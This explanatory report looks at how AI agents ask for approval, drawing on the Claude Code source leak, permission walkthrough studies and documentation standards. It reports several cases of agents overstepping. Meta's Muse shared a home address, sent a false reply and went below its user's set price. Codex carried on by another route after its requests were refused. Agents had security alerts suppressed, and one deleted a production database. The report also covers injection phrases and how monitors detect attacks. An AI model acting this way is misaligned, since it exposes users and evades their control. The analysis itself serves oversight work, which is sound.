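### What Anthropic exposed in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with an internal debugging file included. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the file, and within hours other developers had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the version, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

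An Anthropic spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, said someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. The leaked code did not include the Claude model, so it could not show what Anthropic had taught the model in training.

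The Claude Code source leak did show how the harness limits the model. *Inside Claude Code*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that each of more than 40 tools has its own permission gate, separate from the language model. *What the Claude Code Source Leak Reveals* (Crosley, 2026) reports that commands the agent tries to run on the user's computer also go through 23 numbered security checks. Crosley, a developer who maintains a guide to Claude Code, infers that a real incident prompted each check. That is possible, but a careful engineer could also have written many of them before any incident occurred.

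Crosley also describes the automatic reviewer, which in the leaked version was a separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compared each action with the user's request instead of judging only whether the command looked dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code went back to asking the user. Anthropic had already documented these two thresholds, so the leak let outsiders check a published account against the code, which they can rarely do with a closed product. The code could not show how often the reviewer makes the right decision.

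The most criticized instructions, in a file called undercover.ts, applied when Anthropic's staff used Claude Code on public software projects. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* quotes an instruction that the agent's descriptions of code changes "MUST NOT contain ANY Anthropic-internal information". The agent also had to omit the usual credit to an AI co-author and any mention of Claude Code, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Goes Open Source*.

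Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* recounts that critics objected most to an instruction to write these descriptions as a human developer would. Others thought the file was mainly meant to keep the code names of unreleased models secret. Both readings fit the text. Hiding a code name protects Anthropic's plans without harming the project's maintainers, but removing the AI credit withholds information they may need, particularly if they have banned AI contributions. The Register's article on the leak, *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up*, suggests that such bans may have prompted the instruction. Anthropic's statement to the press addressed the release error but not the undercover file.

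Much of the leaked code was not running for ordinary users. *Anthropic Goes Open Source* counts 44 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, and estimates that about 20 of them controlled features Anthropic had built but not released.

| Part of the code | What it does | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission gates | Control each tool separately | In use |
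| Automatic reviewer | Approves or blocks actions in place of the user | In use in Auto mode |
| Undercover instructions | Hide internal names and AI authorship in public projects | For Anthropic staff only |
| Decoy tools | Add false tool descriptions to mislead anyone training a rival model on Claude's output | Behind a flag; unclear who had it switched on |
| Kairos | Works in the background and acts on things it notices | Switched off |

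Kairos, which Trend Micro describes as an always-running mode of Claude Code, is the feature most relevant to sensitive actions because it would start work without a request, as OpenAI's dots now do. But The Batch reports that the flags for such features were set to "false" in the published program. The code is evidence of what Anthropic was building, and a user in March 2026 had no reason to think Claude Code was already acting this way.

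### How far leaked instructions can be trusted

The Claude Code source is much better authenticated than the Operator prompt because Anthropic confirmed that the code was its own, while Willison's post on Operator includes no confirmation from OpenAI. A language model can invent a convincing system prompt, and a model trained on OpenAI's confirmation rules could paraphrase them accurately. The prompt's agreement with the system card is therefore only moderate evidence that the wording is exact. Its detailed tool descriptions make it more credible because they follow an unusual format that Willison had previously seen in OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. An identical copy obtained independently would be stronger evidence.

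Anthropic's confirmation does not cover every circulating copy of its code or every account of it. According to Trend Micro, criminals exploited the leak within 24 hours by offering malware labeled as Claude Code. Analysts also made mistakes. Crosley, who relied on other people's analyses of the code, wrote that undercover mode runs in all contexts and rewrites the model's text before the user sees it. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* reports that it runs only when an Anthropic employee is working in a public repository. claudefa.st, a website about Claude Code, adds that Anthropic removes the function from the program it ships to everyone else. The quoted instructions support the narrower account, because they tell the model that it is working in a public repository.

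Leaked text also goes out of date. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents in July 2026. For Claude Code, it had to use the March code, although the program was by then at version 2.1.206, and it warns that the newer version may differ. In August, Anthropic made Auto mode the default on several plans, so even an accurate reading of the March code would now mislead some users about when Claude Code asks for permission.

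Operator's rules have also become outdated. Operator was supposed to ask before moving files, but OpenAI's later guide for developers lets an agent move them if the user's request already allowed it. Operator also had to leave CAPTCHAs to the user, while the guide lets an agent solve one after asking.

Leaked prompts may become less informative even when they are genuine and current. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the eleven agents they studied with versions from three months earlier, and found that companies were moving behavioural rules out of prompts and into configuration. A leaked prompt from a newer agent could therefore omit a rule that an older prompt would have contained.

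### The case for keeping instructions secret

The main security argument for secrecy is that published details help attackers. OpenAI says it left attack details and later fixes out of the ChatGPT agent system card because they could serve as a "roadmap". It makes a related argument in a post about protecting its Atlas browser. OpenAI counts its knowledge of its own defences, its computing power and its access to the inner workings of its models as advantages over outside attackers, which let it find some attacks before criminals do.

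Paz raised a similar concern that Claude Code's leaked source could help sophisticated attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models and get around existing safeguards. Crosley disagrees, arguing that the command checks follow fixed rules and do not depend on secrecy. That argument holds for the harmful commands the checks cover, but a published list also makes it easier to find the commands they miss. The malware campaign that followed the leak is weak evidence for either side, because it exploited people's curiosity about the code rather than the permission rules in it.

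Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Nolan notes that a competitor could use the leaked code to learn how Claude Code's harness works and improve its own product. The harness is valuable. *Anthropic Goes Open Source* reports that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year in early 2026. Rivals do copy one another. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which a user's own small programs can run, and could import Claude Code sessions and settings.

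OpenAI and Mistral accept that drawback and develop their coding agents in the open, which suggests that a company can publish its harness and still compete. Google seems less convinced. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it developed Gemini CLI in the open but released the successor, Antigravity CLI, without source code.

The commercial argument for secrecy is much stronger for some information than for the rest. A company may take years to perfect the way its agent manages memory, and rivals could use a list of unreleased features to prepare for them. Publishing a rule that the agent asks before deleting a file would reveal little that a competitor could not learn by subscribing. Users would lose very little if companies kept only information like memory designs and unreleased features secret.

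### Why attackers may not need the prompt

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions without seeing its exact wording, by using the product and observing how it responds.

OWASP acknowledges that a leak can cause harm. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day, and attackers who learn of the limit get around it. But knowing a limit does not by itself allow anyone to exceed it. The bank's mistake was to let a language model enforce the limit. OWASP recommends leaving such decisions to ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time and can be audited. That software would block a $6,000 transfer whether or not the limit was public.

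This advice is about building secure products, and OWASP does not ask companies to publish their prompts. A company that follows the advice can still keep a prompt private for commercial reasons. But the company would find it harder to argue that publishing the prompt endangers users, because a well-designed product should remain safe after a leak.

Agents are a harder case than the bank's chatbot. Ordinary software can compare a payment with a limit, but it cannot easily decide whether an email is sensitive enough to need approval. A company has to leave some of these decisions to a model, which may follow written instructions, so part of the product's security depends on the prompt. Publishing the prompt could help someone find any gaps in its wording.

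In OpenAI's test of its dots agents, simulated attacks failed even though the attacking system had the confirmation policy. This suggests that the danger of disclosing instructions is limited, at least for confirmation policies, though real attackers may be more inventive than simulated ones.

Secrecy also hinders users more than attackers. *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) reports that details of Claude Code's internals had circulated for many months among people who had taken the program apart. Anyone with the skill and motivation to attack Claude Code could probably have learned much of this before March. A bookkeeper deciding whether to give an agent access to an employer's accounts usually lacks the skill or the time, and depends on what the AI company publishes.

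Companies can often disclose more than they first choose to. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison (2025) complained that the announcement gave too little detail about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to a system card from July. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, then posted the most detailed explanation Willison had yet seen. OpenAI either did not think this information was too dangerous to publish at launch, or changed its mind within days.

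### Rules, thresholds and attack signatures

The security argument for secrecy is weakest for rules about when an agent asks for approval. Anyone with an account can discover many of these rules by giving the agent ordinary tasks, so an attacker gains little from a published list. An attacker might learn which actions need no approval, but if that knowledge is enough to cause serious harm, the company should change the rule. Users gain much more from publication. If OpenAI had published the rule about intermediate steps, Operator's users would have known to supervise the agent on forms that ask for personal details and to check the whole basket before approving an order.

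Exact thresholds need more care, because the risk of publishing them depends on what they control. Anthropic's limits of three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total help users predict when a long task may stop and wait for them. Publishing these limits seems to add little security risk, and Anthropic did so before the leak. Publishing a spending threshold is riskier. If an agent pays every invoice below $50 without asking, a fraudster who knows the amount can stay under it. The account holder still needs to know the figure, since it determines how much money can leave the account unnoticed. A company could show each customer the threshold in their account settings without publishing a single figure for everyone.

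Secrecy is easiest to justify for signatures, the patterns that a monitoring system uses to recognise an attack. An attacker who has the patterns can test against them in private, but they don't help a user who wants to know what the agent will do with an invoice. Secrecy also gives the company time, because a new pattern works best before attackers learn to avoid it. When testers found new attacks on Operator, OpenAI updated its prompt injection monitor and raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in one day.

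Even here, companies can publish how well the system works without disclosing what it looks for. OpenAI reported that the Operator monitor missed one of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. A customer can use these figures to estimate how much protection to expect and how often the monitor will interrupt ordinary work. The 77 attempts came from OpenAI's own test sessions, so the monitor might do worse against attacks its testers had not thought of.

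Companies should also tell users that a detection system exists, particularly if it acts on their data. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Code had been adding an invisible marker to some requests since April. The marker was aimed at people who connected through proxies in China or through rival AI companies, and Anthropic had not mentioned it in any release notes. Anthropic could have told customers that Claude Code marks some requests, and why, without publishing the marker's exact form, which would have defeated its purpose.

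## What do outside tests and accidents reveal about how agents behave?

Outside tests and accidents show that an agent's permissions can be broader than its user believes, and that some settings do less than their labels suggest. In mid-2026, Claude created an email draft without asking, under a setting that was supposed to make it ask first. That September, Meta's agent Muse gave a stranger its user's home address, apparently under a permission the user had granted. The evidence comes from a few products, a survey and some individual incidents, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

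### How a walkthrough works

Michael and Roesner examined agents using the walkthrough method, which Light, Burgess and Duguay set out in 2018 for studying apps. They set up each product in a clean environment, such as a private browsing window, with an account created for the study. They looked through the menus to find out which permissions a new user could set, then granted a few. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and the desktop agents access to a folder on the computer.

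Next, the researchers gave each agent a task it should have been able to finish, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the task under every available setting, starting a fresh session each time. Finally, they withdrew the agent's permission and checked whether it failed at the task and whether the menus showed the change. They needed both checks because a menu can show that access has ended while the agent still has it.

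They did this in late May and early June 2026 with five products from two companies: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a browser on a remote computer. When a result surprised them, they repeated the walkthrough in a new session.

This method is much better for disproving a promise than for measuring reliability. If a product is supposed to ask every time, one action taken without asking shows that it doesn't. But ten correct requests for approval would be weak evidence that it will ask the hundredth time, especially if that comes at the end of a long task.

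### An email draft that nobody approved

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A user who wanted to decide on each use of a tool had to choose "Needs approval". The unapproved draft did little harm, since it would stay in the mailbox until someone sent it, but the only stricter setting was "Blocked", which meant giving up the tool.

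Michael and Roesner could examine this case more closely than the others because Claude's tool calls appeared in the browser's console, a panel for web developers. The tag there, "approvalRequired: false", shows that some part of Anthropic's software had already determined that no approval was needed, though it doesn't identify which part. It is therefore unlikely that the product tried to ask and the question failed to appear.

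The log is consistent with the researchers' inference that there was an automatic reviewer, but also with at least two other explanations. Anthropic might have had a fixed rule that exempted drafts, or a bug might have kept the user's menu choice from reaching the server that applies it. The repeat tests gave the same result each time, which makes a momentary glitch unlikely but doesn't rule out a fixed rule or a lasting bug.

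A further test could help separate these explanations by changing only the request and keeping the tool and setting the same. If Claude created a draft without asking when the user had requested one, but asked first when it started a reply on its own initiative, something would have to be interpreting the conversation, as a reviewer does. If Claude never asked about drafts, whatever the user had written, a fixed rule or a bug would be more likely.

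When the researchers asked Claude why it had not sought approval, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. This fits the idea of a reviewer, but it is weak evidence. A language model can produce a plausible reason from the conversation alone, and nothing suggests that Claude could see how the software had set the tag.

A dispute over Muse shows how unreliable such explanations can be. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had obtained his private messages from his Mac even though Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that protects such data, was off. Muse told him that it was syncing his notifications. Meta rejected Muse's explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. The company said that Muse could read messages only if the user had turned on both Full Disk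 Access and a separate connector, and that even a bug could not bypass these requirements.

Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, independently checked part of Meta's claim. Reece develops a Mac app and added code to it that tried to read the Messages database, but macOS blocked the attempt. When Reece tried again through another program that already had access, macOS displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece concludes that Muse made up its explanation. The tests support Meta's claim about the database, but they don't quite prove Reece's conclusion because they covered stored messages and not notifications. Reece also acknowledges that it is very hard to reconstruct what happened on Aten's computer.

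An agent's account of its own behaviour can still be a useful lead to check against a log. In Claude's case, the log shows that the product did not require approval, but it does not confirm the reason Claude gave.

Michael and Roesner told Anthropic what they had found but don't mention a reply in their paper. Anthropic's later documentation of Auto mode makes their inference more plausible, and the company may have been testing an early version of that mode in June. Whether the researchers' findings influenced the documentation is unclear. Cowork users can now choose Manual mode, so the complaint that nobody can turn the reviewer off no longer applies there.

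### Permissions that outlast the task

In the walkthrough of Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that permission. But old sessions stayed in the app's history, and reopening one restored its permissions, although the product's warning suggested otherwise.

If a user lets Cowork clear out a downloads folder in June and returns to the same conversation in August only to ask what it deleted, the agent can still delete files in that folder. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, the user could permanently prevent this only by uninstalling the app or using the computer's own access controls, if it had suitable ones.

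Codex was clearer about its automatic reviewer. The setting was visible, off by default, and easy to turn off again. But it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not leave routine test commands to the reviewer while personally approving anything that deleted files.

In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. They also found an additional check that made the product stricter. When they asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. The request was harmless and came from the user, but it looked like a prompt injection.

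ChatGPT's agent mode gave users no permissions to set. It opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do the same. Michael and Roesner probably go too far in concluding that users had no opportunity to approve or deny what it did, because OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before consequential steps and reported that it usually did so in tests. But opening a mailbox may not have counted as one of those steps, and users could not make the agent ask more often. They had to rely on the model to recognise when it should ask.

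Some of these results are out of date, because OpenAI has withdrawn agent mode and ChatGPT now offers several permission levels for connected apps. The researchers' general observation is less dated. They found that products tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to hand the decision to a model that the user could barely see or control. They also warn that frequent questions can make it look as if the user has control when they don't.

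Another study suggests that these weaknesses extend beyond two companies. Zhang and Wang examined the permissions of 18 web agents in a study presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. As Michael and Roesner summarise the findings, the permissions were often too coarse, and options for withdrawing access were missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found a gap between what a user approves on screen and the access the system then receives. Cowork's lingering folder permissions fit the findings about withdrawing access and about this gap. The two studies may cover some of the same products, so they may not be entirely independent.

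### How people decide what to approve

Most agents leave important decisions to their users. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or practical use as of April 2026. The three most common protections were rules written in advance, requests for approval during a task, and limits on what the agent can reach, each present in at least 14 of the systems. All three depend on someone making a sensible choice.

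For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes each. Twelve of the practitioners used Claude Code. The researchers then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 people completed. Eight respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

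The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, Reddit and social networks, and just over half worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about agents were probably more likely to take part. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Despite these weaknesses, the survey gives a useful picture of the limits practitioners set on agents.

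| Request from the agent | Response among the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98.1% more likely to grant it |
| Access in an isolated environment | 82.2% more likely to grant it |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less likely to grant it |
| Deleting files | 69.2% less likely to grant it; 23.4% would never do so |
| Full administrator access | 56.1% would never grant it |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% would never grant it |
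| Sensitive data | 61.7% would never grant it |

Companies sell Muse, dots and Cowork partly on their ability to work through an inbox, so the practitioners' answer on email is striking. They mostly use agents for programming and have less need to share their mail, but they also know the technology well, and they are refusing access that ordinary customers grant on the first day.

Their caution is less consistent when a request appears on the screen. Only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a person who almost always clicks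 yes is likely to miss one that should be refused.

In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, partly because people set most of their rules to "ask" and so still had to decide during the task. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went too far.

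This weakens the case for relying on confirmation for every sensitive action. It also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues advise companies not to assume that someone who has repeatedly clicked "allow" wants the agent to stop asking, since that person may have been tired or in a hurry.

When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records such as audit logs, 56.1% (60 people) wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 47.7% (51 people) wanted more transparency about the agent's activity. However, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they lack time or there is too much of it, so more information would not necessarily help them. A short record of deleted files and sent messages would probably get more attention than a full transcript.

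Finer control is hard to build without adding work for the user. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for agent permissions. None combined low effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial products mostly did allow this, except for folders in Cowork. Companies therefore can't adopt a finished solution from the research, but they could tell users when a model is making the decision.

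In two of the interviews, practitioners described a problem that finer permissions alone would not solve. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well, which was within its permissions but went beyond the request. Another practitioner used Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for approval. After the practitioner refused several requests, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. That route may have been a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the refusals.

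### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Muse's most widely reported accident also began with a broad permission. When Meta launched the agent on September 8, 2026, it advertised that Muse could negotiate for its users and get a better price for a car. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised that Muse would check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel had to approve anything Muse sent to the internet, and users could see a complete record of what Muse had done and planned to do.

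Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), published that day, was more specific about when Muse would not ask. It reported that Sentinel could allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, and that lower-risk tasks the user had already authorised would go ahead. Meta's executives worried that people would approve requests by reflex if Muse asked about every small step, and the survey of practitioners suggests they were right. But neither account specified whether accepting an offer or giving out an address counted as lower-risk.

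Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. The buyer drove for half an hour and arrived late in the evening, when Robb was out. The buyer received an automatic reply from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", and eventually left angry. Robb knew nothing about it until Muse reported the failed pickup, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

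At first it was unclear whether Muse had broken its rules. On September 28, Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that Muse might have acted on authorisation it already had. By October, it appeared that Muse did have authorisation. Robb had learned that Muse was able to disclose his pickup address because he had granted it an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He told the Associated Press that he had still expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

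That expectation was reasonable, because Meta had promised a check before the agent sent an email, and a message that gives a stranger a home address is more sensitive than most emails. But the permission applied to the service, not to the content of each message. Someone who allows an agent to answer buyers is probably thinking of questions about the keyboard's condition, and may not think of the address until a buyer asks for it.

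Sentinel might not have helped, because Meta describes it as checking Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted, and the user had granted this one. An automatic reviewer that only compares actions with permissions can catch an agent that exceeds them, but it will pass a harmful action that they allow. An agent that followed OpenAI's guide for developers, which calls for separate approval to disclose private data, could chat with buyers freely and stop for approval when one asked where to come.

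The reply claiming that Robb was at home was a different failure, because no permission could have made it true. Muse later told Robb that such replies shouldn't claim he was home when it couldn't verify this. That is sensible, but the Aten dispute is a reason not to treat Muse's account of itself as proof of how the error arose. Asking Robb before the pickup would have prevented both problems, because he would have said that he was going out.

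Muse also went against an explicit instruction. It seemingly suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment. Ordinary software can enforce a price limit by comparing two numbers, so Meta could prevent this kind of mistake without asking the user anything.

Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, but it has not publicly linked any change to the case. Meta's clearest account of Muse's approvals, *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), came two months after launch. It explains that purchases need approval every time, while for other tasks users can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. Users can also set how often Muse checks in. The page does not mention the incident. Axios had already reported in September that permissions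 could be limited to a task or a period, so at least part of the page is a clearer explanation of existing controls.

The new text would have warned Robb that an "always allow" permission can stop Muse from asking for approval. It is still unclear whether Muse would ask before sending messages like the ones that caused the trouble, because Meta says both that Muse waits for approval before actions such as sending an email and that users can waive approval for tasks other than purchases. Meta also says that each approval covers only what the user approved, but Robb had approved more than he realised. A list of what "always allow" covers on Marketplace would have been more useful to him. He has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

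### Deletions and misread instructions

Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, but some accidents are harder to repair. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data the company's software relied on. The general risk was already public, since OpenAI had reported a month earlier that its GPT-5.4 often failed to preserve a user's work in a difficult coding test. But a business can't tell from one model's published error rate what an agent can delete with the access it has been given.

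The practitioners' habits suggest a more practical protection. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete an entire drive, asks the agent to justify any deletion, prefers to do the deleting personally, and keeps backups. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission request show whether the user can reverse the action and how. For a database, the request would need to show whether a recent backup exists, and the backup would have to be stored where the agent can't delete it.

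OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its coding agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One agent responded to a ban on Slack messages by having security alerts suppressed. Under OpenAI's published Model Spec, agents were already supposed to stay within the agreed scope and limit side effects, which on a natural reading rules out what the agent did. But the agent may have counted the alerts as messages, in which case suppressing them would have seemed a more thorough way to follow its instructions.

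The practitioner who refused several of Codex's requests had the opposite worry, that the agent had taken each refusal too narrowly. In both cases the user didn't say exactly what was off limits, and the agent decided without checking. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. That would help with refusals, but it would not have stopped an agent from applying a ban on messages to alerts as well.

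The October revision of the Model Spec makes OpenAI's intention clearer, but an agent could still misclassify an alert as an ordinary message and judge its action compliant. A company can guard against this more reliably by keeping its alerts out of the agent's control, so that the agent can't affect them however broadly it interprets an instruction.

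## Which documentation standards cover an agent's rules for action?

None of the main documentation standards requires a company to publish its rules for when its agent asks for approval. The older formats describe models and data. The technical standards that connect agents to tools and to each other include short labels that the supplier writes and nobody has to verify. The AI Agent Index has a field for approvals, but outside researchers fill it in from whatever they can find. A 2025 proposal called the Policy Card could hold a complete set of rules, but a company could adopt it and keep the card private.

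### From model cards to system cards

The model card dates from when most models classified things and did not act. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany each released model. The document has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper's two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Neither used tools, so the format has no section on actions or approvals.

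Datasheets and data cards do a similar job for data. They record what a dataset contains, how people collected and processed it, and what it is for, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). The same paper reports a concern that model cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output.

Two parts of the model card are still useful for agents. The intended use section lists out-of-scope uses, which could include payments. The metrics section can give decision thresholds, the scores at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. If a company's automatic reviewer is a classifier, its model card could show how readily it blocks an action and how often it is wrong. But Mitchell and colleagues say the model details section does not require anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. A company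 could therefore complete the card without explaining how it trained a model to ask before paying.

System cards are closer to what a user needs because they cover a deployed system. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022) combined system cards with a benchmark for accountability. AI companies now call their own safety reports system cards and decide what to include. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) classifies system cards as descriptive or advisory because they summarise risks, safeguards and performance without setting binding rules for the product.

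Without a fixed template, a company can report a result in one card and omit it from the next, as OpenAI did with its separate score for editing permissions. If the cards had followed a standard form with a line for permission changes, readers would have seen that the line was blank.

### Audit cards and the conditions of a test

An audit card documents an evaluation. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a template with six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

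The fields on scope and access matter most for agents. Under scope, auditors state whether they tested the model alone or with its scaffolding (another name for parts of the harness). Under access, they state whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI claims that its production harness and system prompt can cut attacks more than a hundredfold. This claim would be much easier to interpret with both fields filled in for each side of the comparison.

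The template also includes a question about when a result will become obsolete, for instance after a change in the system's components. A rewrite of the confirmation policy would be an obvious reason to consider OpenAI's scores on how often an agent asks for confirmation obsolete.

The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each topic, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. Scope averaged 1.25, but access averaged only 0.35, with seven reports giving minimal information and the other 13 giving none. The average was lower still, at 0.15, for how the company chose and paid the auditors. These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, and the sample is too old to show how companies report on today's agents.

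Even a perfect audit card would not replace publishing the agent's rules. It could show that an agent with all its safeguards on asked for approval before 95% of test payments, even if the company kept the policy that defines a payment private.

### Agent cards for products

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, has the most relevant fields of any format that describes a product. These fields on its agent cards bear directly on sensitive actions:

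- Action space: which tools can change things, and whether the agent can affect the real world without human approval
- User approval requirements: which actions need approval, whether one approval covers later actions, and whether the user can revoke it
- Execution monitoring: how users can see what the agent did, either live or afterwards
- Emergency stop: how to halt the agent, particularly one that runs continuously or starts by itself
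- Technical guardrails: the main protections, and for platforms that build agents, when those protections are active
- Sandboxing: where the agent runs and what it can reach from there

A company that answered all of these questions properly would tell users most of what they need. In practice the answers are brief, averaging 14 words per filled field. The approval entry for Claude Code lists three triggers (running commands, editing files, and reading files outside the starting folder) but omits how long an approval lasts and whether the user can revoke it.

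Businesses may also keep cards for the agents they use. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) proposes an inventory of agent cards that record each agent's owner, tools, expected behaviours, risk assessment and level of autonomy. It also calls for evidence of least privilege, meaning proof that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs and does not inherit all of a person's access. For an agent that pays invoices, this field should show whether it can also open the payroll. The intended readers are executives, developers and security staff, so a card can serve its purpose even if customers and suppliers never see it.

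### Policy Cards

The Policy Card comes closest to a format for a confirmation policy. Mavračić designed it as a structured file that accompanies one deployed agent. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a target, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". Escalation would usually mean referring the action to a person.

A rule for the plumber's invoice could name the bookkeeping agent as the actor, paying as the action, and supplier invoices as the object. The condition could be that the account number differs from the saved one, and the effect would be "require escalation". A manager could add an exception for one supplier, but the file would have to record who approved it, why, and when it expires. Other sections set out which events the company logs, how many days it keeps the logs, and how people may change the policy. Each version has a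 number, so an auditor can compare two versions line by line.

OpenAI's guide for developers already sorts actions in a way that would fit this format with little rewriting. For instance, its treatment of deleting data would become a rule that always requires escalation. Publishing rules in a standard form therefore seems to require little work, at least for a company that has already written them down.

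The format does not guarantee good rules or compliance with them. Mavračić's validator checks that a card is complete and consistent, for example that the company keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. A card that allowed every payment could still pass. Compliance also depends on how the company implements the rules. If ordinary software enforces the card, the agent cannot pay a changed account without escalation, but if the agent only reads the card, it might misapply the rule. The card is also a proposal, and the format does not require companies to publish their cards.

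### Labels that tools carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, and 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index support it. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, and the agent product that uses them is the client. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach annotations to each tool, and a client can use these annotations to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

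A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four behavioural hints and their default values. The last column shows how they apply to a tool that pays invoices.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | For a payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Unclear, since a payment adds a transaction |
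| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | False, if a repeated call pays twice |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Usually true |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change things, destroy them and reach the outside world. But the annotations are optional, many servers leave them out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Claude Cowork seems to apply them inconsistently. On business plans, it follows them by requiring approval for unlabelled tools. When a user sets a tool to "Always allow", however, Auto mode checks the call only if the connector marks the tool as destructive, and Anthropic's wording suggests that a missing label doesn't count as marking it destructive.

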